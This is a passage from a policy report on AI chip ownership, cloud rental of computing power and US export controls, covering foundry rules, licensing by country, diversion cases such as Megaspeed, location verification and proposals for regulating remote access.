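| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Number of such orders | Rents to others |
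|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 22 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 15 | Yes |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 11 | Yes |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 10 | No cloud business |
| Oracle | 1 million | 4 | Yes |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4 | Yes |
| xAI | 550,000 | 2 | Mainly for its own use |

In this group only five companies have a large business renting out chips, and they have promised much of their capacity to existing customers.

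Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Even at the low end, a regulator with Nvidia's complete customer list would miss most of the computing power owned by Google, the world's largest owner. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

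Ownership may have spread out a little since then. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, up 71 percent in a year, while sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195 percent to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The hyperscalers' share fell from about 69 to 56 percent over the year. These figures exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which add to the hyperscalers' share of ownership.

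None of this shows who uses the chips. Hyperscalers rent some of them out, give some to their own AI researchers, and use the rest for products such as search and ad selection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls the ranking of these three uses "quite unclear". At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

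### How AI developers get theirs

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google. Google's own AI lab uses Google's data centers. Meta mostly uses chips it owns but has also signed contracts to rent from Google and CoreWeave. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built two large data centers around Memphis and owns one of them jointly with outside investors. Before building them, it rented computing power and trained its Grok 2 model on Oracle's chips.

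OpenAI's site in Abilene is a real case close to the running example. By September 2025 it had about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, all owned by Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these were about half of the Nvidia computing power Oracle bought in the first nine months of the year. Oracle leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on equipment. So one company can own the building, another can own the chips, and a third can decide how the chips are used.

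The prices in press reports of such deals may cover more than the GPUs they mention. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GPUs for Abilene. Epoch AI points out that racks of that kind typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including network equipment, so 400,000 GPUs should have cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may include buildings or a later expansion.

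Lenders are also part of the chain. Anthropic leases TPUs under a $35 billion deal in which Broadcom has guaranteed $30 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Hindustan Times. Nvidia has said it would cover up to 25 percent of a deal. In other arrangements, an AI company and its investors set up a separate company to own the data center, or a developer pledges its chips as security for a loan. The legal owner may then be a company with no engineers, and if the developer stops paying, the lenders may decide who uses the chips next.

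Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs outright in 2026, and OpenAI has reportedly considered investing in its own computing power. If both buy their own hardware, cloud providers' records will cover less of what the leading developers do.

### Smaller clouds and resellers

Companies that mainly rent out GPUs are called neoclouds. CoreWeave, the largest, grew from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to 250,000 a year later and about 520,000 by the end of 2025. The order would have taken up almost a fifth of its GPUs at the end of 2025. CoreWeave also planned to double its power capacity in 2026 by adding 850 megawatts, and the order would need between a fifth and a quarter of that addition.

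Few other neoclouds could accept the order. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. If that's right, those 15 had an average of fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each, or about 25,000 B200s. There are dozens more neoclouds, some of which are part of "sovereign AI" projects. Companies usually own these projects, but governments promote them to make their countries less dependent on American clouds. Nvidia earned 15 percent of its data center revenue from such projects in 2025.

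Nvidia has good reasons to help small cloud providers grow. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* reports that Nvidia's sales now depend on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back. Several of those buyers also design competing chips. Nvidia has responded by investing in neoclouds and AI companies, and it has conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with suppliers of AI computing power. Regulators can expect this strategy to produce more chip owners, many of them young companies with less experience vetting customers than Microsoft or Amazon.

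A reseller rents computing power from the owner and rents it out again under its own name. Even Microsoft resells capacity from neoclouds, so a developer with a Microsoft contract may be using another company's chips. A well-known company does this just to get more capacity quickly, but when the reseller is obscure, the owner may know nothing about the final user.

### What it costs to rent

Epoch AI assumed a price of $3 per hour for each Blackwell GPU when it modeled CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and the result came close to what the company actually reported. The annual rent for the whole order would be:

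100,000 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.6 billion

Renting the chips for 14 to 18 months would cost a developer as much as buying them, but an owner also needs a data center. It would take almost three years of rent to match the $7.5 billion cost of the similar expansion at Abilene. Providers need to recover this kind of sum, which gives them a reason to ask for multi-year contracts.

Size also affects the purchase price. Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI cites. That discount would save $150 million to $400 million on this order. Mint reported in August that Nvidia's server prices were rising by more than 15 percent in many cases, even for some of its biggest customers.

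Renting is far cheaper for a developer that wants to train one model. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 14,300 B200s for 90 days, and at $3 an hour per chip, renting them costs about $93 million. Buying the same chips would cost $430 million to $570 million. Many more companies can afford to rent than to buy, if a provider will offer them a short contract. A government that watches only large buyers of hardware would miss the companies that rent.

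### Four routes for the order

The developer in the running example could buy the chips, rent them all from one large provider, split the rental among several providers, or rent abroad through a reseller.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who knows the final user | Records | What an authority sees without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The developer, perhaps with investors | Nvidia and the server maker, unless a middleman buys the chips | Sales contracts, serial numbers, shipping papers | A large new data center and its power supply |
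| One large provider | Usually the provider | The provider | Rental contract, invoices, usage data | The provider's data centers and total spending |
| Several providers | Each provider owns its part | Each provider, but none needs to know the total | A separate set of contracts, invoices and usage data at each provider | Several data centers with no visible connection |
| Reseller abroad | A foreign data center company | The reseller, if it checks | Contracts and invoices in two or more countries | At most, the export of the hardware |

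A purchase is hard to hide. The order needs 170 to 180 megawatts, so the electricity company will know about it long before the racks arrive, and the local planning office probably will too. Satellite photographs show the building and its cooling equipment. But once the chips are running, no outside company measures what the developer does with them.

When a developer rents from one large provider, Nvidia may never learn the developer's name. The provider buys chips for many customers at once, so Nvidia sees a bigger order from a company it already knows. But the provider can see how many chips a customer is using, for how long and how intensively, which is most of what a chip seller doesn't know. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that providers have billing records and can get basic technical data on how customers use the hardware.

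Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this data to tell a large training run from a chatbot answering users, and to estimate the total number of operations. A training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, while a chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users' waking hours. Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't check what the customer trained the model on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A customer could also try to disguise its work, and Heim and colleagues say protecting against this is an unsolved problem.

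Dividing the order makes each provider's records less useful. With ten providers, each would rent out 10,000 B200s, which can perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A provider looking for runs of 10²⁶ operations would find none. The developer would train a single model less efficiently, because connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data center, but it could split up experiments and chatbot traffic much more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic already use several providers for ordinary business reasons, so using several isn't a sign that a developer has something to hide.

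Renting through a reseller abroad leaves each company with the least information. The owner of the chips knows the reseller, the reseller knows its customer, and that customer may be acting for someone else. An authority that wants to trace the whole chain needs cooperation from each company and possibly from several governments. The reseller may also be hard to check. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and the missing ones may have gone to China.

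Some Chinese companies reportedly rent leading American chips in other countries, which US export controls allowed as of early 2026. They can sometimes rent from a major provider rather than an obscure reseller. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers.

### What renting changes for a regulator

The rental market gives a regulator fewer chip buyers to check. Most of the world's AI chips belong to five American companies, which have public accounts and permanent addresses and would lose a great deal by breaking the law. Checking their purchases is much easier than checking those of every developer that rents from them. But those checks only establish that a provider such as Microsoft or Oracle received the chips. To find out who is training a model, the regulator has to ask the provider for its customer records and depends on the provider having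 kept good ones.

The answer can also go out of date quickly. A seller checks the buyer and purpose at the time of the sale, but a B200 can stay in use for years. A provider can rent the same 12,500 servers to a drug company in March and an AI developer in April. Controls on exports or sales don't apply to that change because the servers don't cross a border and Nvidia makes no new sale. A developer can just as easily switch GPUs from running a chatbot one month to training its successor the next.

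Provider records help even less with a company that owns its data centers. Google designs its TPUs, pays Broadcom for them, installs them in its own buildings and trains its Gemini models on them. It could move the equivalent of 100,000 B200s from advertising to training by reassigning less than 5 percent of the computing power it owned at the end of 2025. That would require no purchase, rental contract or invoice to an outside customer, and only Google would have usage records.

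## Controls at the foundry and at the point of sale

The United States tries to control AI chips at two points before they reach a data center. TSMC has to determine whose designs it may manufacture at the foundry, and Nvidia or a server maker has to determine who may buy the finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for both. These controls affect an order for 100,000 B200s mainly at the point of sale, because TSMC already knows Nvidia and what it designs.

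### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A B200 can go from a fab in Taiwan to a Taiwanese server factory and then to a data center in Malaysia without ever entering the United States. US export law still applies to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of US technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on US equipment for an essential step. The item doesn't need to contain any American parts, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Legally, a direct product is something "produced directly by the use of technology or software," according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

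The B200 has several links to the United States. Nvidia is an American designer, its engineers use American design software, and TSMC's fabs use machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. A Chinese designer that sends its own chip to TSMC avoids only the first link.

The rule gives BIS authority over the chip but doesn't by itself forbid a sale. Other rules determine which chips need a license, and for which buyers and countries. BIS keeps its authority when a foreign company puts the chip into a foreign-made board or server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

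BIS first applied the foreign direct product rule to AI chips in October 2022. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-made chip. It told exporters to presume that all foreign chipmaking machines contain one. Although US officials can't raid a fab in Taiwan, they can fine TSMC or restrict its access to American machines and software, which it couldn't replace.

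### Controlled chips and forbidden buyers

The 2022 rule covered a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. BIS concluded that some chips outside the rule could train AI models almost as well as those inside it. In October 2023 it issued a replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection speed and added a second measure:

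performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in mm²

A data center chip belongs to the most restricted category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The B200 far exceeds these thresholds, with a TPP of 36,000 and a density of 22.5. The density test prevents designers from avoiding the category by dividing a powerful processor into small chips that each stay under 4,800. A die of only 100 mm² with the B200's density would still be in the category, with a TPP of 2,250. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. BIS kept these thresholds in November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

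The controls also expanded to cover more buyers. The 2022 rule required a license for exports to China. The 2023 rule extended that requirement to other countries, including all those under a US arms embargo, and to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of the 22 embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. Exports to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license too.

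Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that the license requirement applied to these companies wherever they were. Some exporters seem not to have understood this. BIS also keeps an Entity List of specific organizations that need a license for US-controlled goods.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC stopped making chips for it in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator.

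TSMC notified the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but Tom's Hardware's *US bans sales of 14nm and 16nm chips* describes it as an intermediary that Huawei used. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips for AI, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

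The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. That is more than ten times the 200,000 dies in the order for 100,000 B200s, though each B200 die is far more powerful. TSMC made them without recognizing who would get them, and an outside laboratory using a microscope identified the recipient before TSMC did.

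### Why foundries couldn't recognize the chips

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a new rule, foundries were already supposed to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. The bureau explained why this wasn't enough. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could misstate a chip's performance, and its contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design files. Even with access to the files, the foundry might have trouble working out how fast the chip would be. If another company did the packaging, the foundry might never see the finished product.

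The January 2025 rule therefore starts from things that a foundry can check. It presumes that any logic chip made at the 16nm or 14nm node or below is a controlled data center chip. The foundry knows the node because it runs the process. It can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the density typical of that node by the area of the die. Someone then has to overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

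- The designer is on BIS's approved list, or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer, and states that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a second approved list attests to the same thing.

These numbers exempt most consumer products. Apple's M4, a processor for ordinary computers, has 28 billion transistors, whereas the B200 has 208 billion.

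BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent company, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom and MediaTek. It also approved 24 packaging companies, among them TSMC, ASE and Amkor. Nvidia's B200 is still controlled, but the approval lets TSMC accept Nvidia's classification of its other chips without further proof.

Authorized designers, who are trusted less than approved ones, must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that belongs to certain export control groups, and they can't be covered companies. They give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry reports it to BIS every quarter along with the products and quantities it sold them. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire and must investigate further if, for example, the final destination is a freight company or someone seems to be paying too much. BIS's original rule made this status temporary.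 After April 13, 2026, a designer also had to apply for full approval, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied.

### What changed for designers in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS closed the second and third of those exits to many designers. A designer can no longer rely on a foundry's or packager's transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is located in a country for which BIS restricts advanced chips. These countries include China and five that BIS added the same day: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized, and Chinese companies are not eligible for either status.

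Foundries and packagers also need a license to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this immediately affects designers in Israel, which is outside the country groups eligible for authorized status. If an Israeli startup has TSMC make an accelerator, either the startup now needs BIS's approval or TSMC needs a license, even if every customer is American.

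Approval will probably be hardest for new companies. When BIS and other agencies drew up the first list, they considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips and complying with US rules, which a startup does not have.

TSMC quickly told staff to halt affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customer had a US license, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28nm and 40nm processes, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7nm process until that day. TSMC is also looking more closely at customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. It told Reuters only that it would comply with the rules.

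TSMC was also holding shipments for non-Chinese designers, including chips for phones and cars, while it checked those designers, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. BIS had presumed since January 2025 that all chips at these nodes were controlled, although Tom's Hardware describes this as an extension of the controls beyond AI chips. The new rule mostly removed easy ways of showing that a chip wasn't controlled, so the delays may shrink once TSMC has finished checking its customers. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that nobody has said how many shipments TSMC held or for how long.

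Foundry controls work best against a covered company that wants its own accelerator made abroad, since few foundries can make one. Such a company may turn to Chinese foundries instead. The controls have almost no effect on buyers seeking B200s, which TSMC is allowed to make in any quantity.

### A sale, step by step

Suppose a data center company in Malaysia wants the 100,000 B200s, and a Taiwanese server maker will build and ship the machines. The server maker has to follow US rules as if it were American.

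1. It classifies the product. The B200 is a 3A090.a chip, and a server containing it falls under a matching category for computers, 4A090.
2. It identifies the buyer, the buyer's ultimate parent and any other company that will receive or use the servers. It compares their names with the Entity List and finds out whether any of them is a covered company.
3. It establishes the final destination, which may differ from the first delivery address.
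4. It asks what the chips are for. A data center rule that took effect the same day also requires it to find out whether the buyer will rent much of the computing power to covered companies.
5. It applies to BIS for a license, or documents why it doesn't need one.
6. It keeps its records and sends BIS any reports that the rules require.

The seller can't protect itself by asking few questions, because export law counts "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A seller that notices a warning sign has to resolve it before shipping. But it still relies largely on company registers and the buyer's own statements, and some countries' registers contain little information about who really owns a company.

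In December 2026, the answer at step 5 depends on both the place and the buyer:

| Where the B200s go | Who receives them | License? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A US cloud provider | No, because nothing is exported |
| Japan | A Japanese company | Usually not |
| Japan | The subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| Malaysia | The subsidiary of a US cloud provider | No, if the seller reports every month |
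| Malaysia | A Malaysian company | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | A recipient approved by name | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Any other company | Yes |
| China | Any company | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |

Even where the table shows no license requirement, the seller needs a license if it knows about a prohibited use, including the remote use in step 4.

### From a worldwide limit to five countries

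Until November 2026, a sale to the Malaysian company would not have needed a license unless the buyer was a covered company or the seller knew about a prohibited use. The Biden administration had tried to change that with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025. The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide but exempted many transactions. As Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explains, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had easy access, embargoed countries had almost none, and most of the world was in between.

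A customer in the middle tier could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to the National Law Review (2026). That is about 750 B200s. Above that, the rule capped each country at 790 million TPP through 2027, with separate allowances for data center operators that the US government had vetted. The order for 100,000 B200s, at 3.6 billion TPP, would have been more than four times a country's cap.

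The case for such a limit was that it would cap diversion without BIS having to spot every bad buyer. If a country can import only 22,000 B200s, nobody can divert 100,000 from it. But the limit also applied to honest buyers, and critics warned that it would offend friendly governments and send customers to Chinese suppliers.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that it no longer planned a replacement. Four months later BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also tightened the foundry controls, formally withdrew the rule.

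That rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS judges each application separately and considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates. The rule sets no numerical limit, so a buyer can't know in advance whether 100,000 chips are too many. BIS can also add countries, which gives other governments a reason to investigate diversion before they are listed.

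Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if the seller reports to BIS every month. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties and their parents, the final destination, any other users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports would give BIS a running list of who received which chips in five important markets, which it has lacked. Because they arrive after the shipment, they can help BIS notice a suspicious pattern but can't stop the first delivery.

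The exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage in Southeast Asia, because they can install chips while local competitors wait for licenses. BIS evidently considers American companies safer, and they do have more to lose in an American court. That doesn't guarantee compliance, since employees of Supermicro, also an American company, face charges over shipments to China.

### Conflicting accounts of the United Arab Emirates

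Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) need a license. When BIS changed the country's status in July 2026, Freifeld reported for Reuters that the UAE companies G42 and Core42, and US companies operating there such as Amazon and xAI, no longer needed licenses for AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs objected in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the press had overstated the change, because BIS had widened exceptions for recipients approved by name and left the license requirements in place. In December, Holland & Knight listed the UAE among the places facing a new license requirement under the November rule, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and BIS's summary mention only the five other countries.

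In the July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips throughout the UAE, except for the UAE government, two local AI companies, and certain US companies and their subsidiaries. This resolves most of the disagreement between Reuters, which was right about the companies it named, and Squire Patton Boggs, which was right about everyone else. The November requirement is probably new only in form. BIS had based the UAE restriction on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so it needed a separate provision once it withdrew that rule.

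The two local companies must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply for approval again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define that phrase. A seller with a large order from either company would have to check whether it can deliver all the chips before that date.

### What China may buy

The United States has relaxed its policy toward China for some chips. Until January 2026, BIS refused licenses by default for high-performance AI chips going to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The B200 is too powerful to qualify. At the same time as the policy change, the United States introduced a tariff on chips in the eligible performance range.

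The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exports to China. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making more for China won't take foundry capacity away from American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to avoid giving prohibited users remote access.

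The rule published in the Federal Register also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. The limit will stop rising once American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so about 227,000 H200s would equal the 100,000 B200s. A Chinese company that obtained licenses for that many could legally have the same computing power, though it would need more servers and electricity, and some training jobs would run less efficiently. The number of licenses BIS grants therefore matters at least as much as the performance limit.

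### How diversion comes to light

The best-known diversion case involves the Singapore provider Megaspeed, which served Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Commerce agents and Singapore police then inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case.

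A visit made Nvidia itself suspicious of Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that Megaspeed had not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether servers went somewhere other than their declared destination.

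Another case surfaced when TechInsights opened a Huawei accelerator. A third surfaced when a Chinese university with links to defense institutions published procurement notices showing that it had bought two H200s through a local supplier, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits chips smuggled to China at Senate hearing*. Export paperwork alone doesn't seem to have exposed the problem in any of the three cases. Someone had to examine a chip, visit a building or read a document that the seller never saw. Because all of these cases were discovered, they can't show what share of diversion goes unnoticed.

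Estimates of the total are correspondingly weak. Tom's Hardware values the chips at issue in the Megaspeed case at $7.5 billion, which would buy about 190,000 to 250,000 B200s, or roughly two orders of this size. It also cites unnamed sources who say that smugglers moved 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs. At B200 prices those would be worth $45 billion to $60 billion, so the two figures can't describe the same chips unless most of them were much cheaper than B200s. That many GPUs would also be comparable to all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The 1.5 million figure is best treated as a rumor until someone publishes records that support it.

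Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He said the chips had leaked out further along a complicated supply chain, "from our customers' customers' customer," and that Nvidia had complied with the law and never knowingly diverted anything. He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling involving Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The newspaper calls the testimony Nvidia's general counsel gave a day earlier contradictory.

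Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling. She said he had claimed to have counted every Megaspeed chip, and that some of those chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang's explanation is plausible, since Nvidia often sells through server makers and can lose sight of a chip two or three companies later, but it doesn't explain the delay over Megaspeed. Huang said he had learned of a federal investigation sometime in 2024, yet Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a permitted customer until June 2025. He also had a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, which he said he hadn't reported to Nvidia's board or the government. A control that relies on the seller's judgment is weaker when the seller earns billions from the customer, and weaker still when its chief executive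 has a personal reason to trust that customer.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Better detection wouldn't have prevented the delay, because officials already suspected Megaspeed.

### Checking where the chips are

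The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would make missing chips easier to notice. It would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location and require sellers to report signs of diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China. The Korea Times reports that both bills have bipartisan support, but neither is law. Warren said that Nvidia had lobbied successfully to keep similar measures out of the previous year's defense bill.

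A chip doesn't need a satellite receiver to show roughly where it is. A trusted server can send it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. It could be in Malaysia, and a few more servers would narrow down the area.

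A slow reply is harder to interpret. A busy network can delay a reply from Malaysia until it looks like one from China, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. The method can therefore confirm that chips are where they should be, but it can only raise suspicions about the rest, which someone still has to check in person. The method would also fail if an attacker copied a chip's secret key and replied from a different machine.

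Nvidia has objected most strongly to "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It argues that hackers or hostile governments could exploit any built-in remote control. This is a serious argument against kill switches but a much weaker one against location checks, which don't require the ability to disable a chip. Nvidia announced optional location software for its data center GPUs in late 2025, and Huang told senators that the company now had technology to track its chips and an intelligence team to monitor its supply chain. Because the software is optional, honest customers can use it to show that they are honest, but smugglers can decline to install it.

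Foreign customers' trust is a harder problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its chips, citing American calls for tracking. Buyers elsewhere may also dislike equipment that reports to a US company or agency, and might prefer a supplier that doesn't require such reporting. Congress could reduce this distrust by limiting the chip to responding to a simple location query and letting outside experts inspect the code, though that wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to American monitoring in principle.

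Ordinary inspections could achieve much of the same result, and they would also work for chips without the new technology. If an inspector picks servers at random from the delivery records and asks to see each one, the chance of noticing a problem is:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of servers checked. If a tenth of the order's 12,500 servers were missing, an inspector who checked only 30 would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a similar chance. A thorough visit might take a few days, which is little time for an order worth billions of dollars.

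The inspector must choose which servers to check and be able to treat a refusal as a failed inspection. Nvidia's staff had no power to open Megaspeed's boxes, but Nvidia could make inspection a condition of sale, and BIS could make it a condition of a license. Inspectors would also need the host country's permission and would have to make repeat visits, because a single visit shows only where the servers were that day.

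Neither inspections nor signed replies show who is using the chips. All 100,000 B200s could be in Malaysia, as the buyer declared, and answer every query on time, yet be used all year to train a model for a company in Beijing.

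## Controls on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a company in Beijing could probably have rented chips in Malaysia legally. US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer that rents a GPU over a network receives none of these. BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the agency's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

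This advice mattered little until October 2022, when the United States restricted chip sales to China and renting became the obvious alternative to buying. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers. Smuggling probably explains some of those imports, though companies that can rent chips have less reason to smuggle them.

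In May 2025, chip sellers had to start treating a data center's rental of computing power to train AI models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country as a warning sign of military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also advised sellers to check data centers above 10 megawatts more closely. Ordinary commercial rentals still seemed to be legal.

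### Proposals before the rule

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should regulate AI partly through cloud providers, and described four roles that providers could play:

- As securers, they protect their customers' models and their own systems from theft.
- As record keepers, they establish who their large customers are and how much computing power each one uses, and share this with the government when the law requires it.
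- As verifiers, they check whether a customer's statements about its work are true, such as the size of a training run.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Verification is difficult because providers normally can't look at a customer's code or data.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make some of the record keeping compulsory. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for these reports, set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identification requirement rested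 on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021, so the government could revive it without Congress.

The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct approach by extending export controls to remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced it in 2025. He told Congress that existing controls on physical exports didn't cover remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

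### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

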